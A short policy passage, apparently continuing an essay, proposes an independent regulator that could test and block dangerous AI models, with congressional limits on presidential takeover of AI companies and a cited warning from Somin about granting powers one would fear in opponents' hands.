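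An independent regulator could test and block dangerous models without owning shares or running research. To limit abuse, Congress could require it to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and defend its decisions in court. Congress could also prohibit the president from using export controls or emergency orders to bypass this process, and require a new law before any seizure. Somin advises supporters not to give a government powers that they would fear in their opponents' hands.

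This design is meant to satisfy the demand for control without making it easy for the government to take ownership. It would work only if the regulator were independent, because a president who could dismiss its leaders at will could direct its decisions. Congress could also remove the limits in a war, but a company would still gain some protection because the president would need Congress to vote for a takeover.
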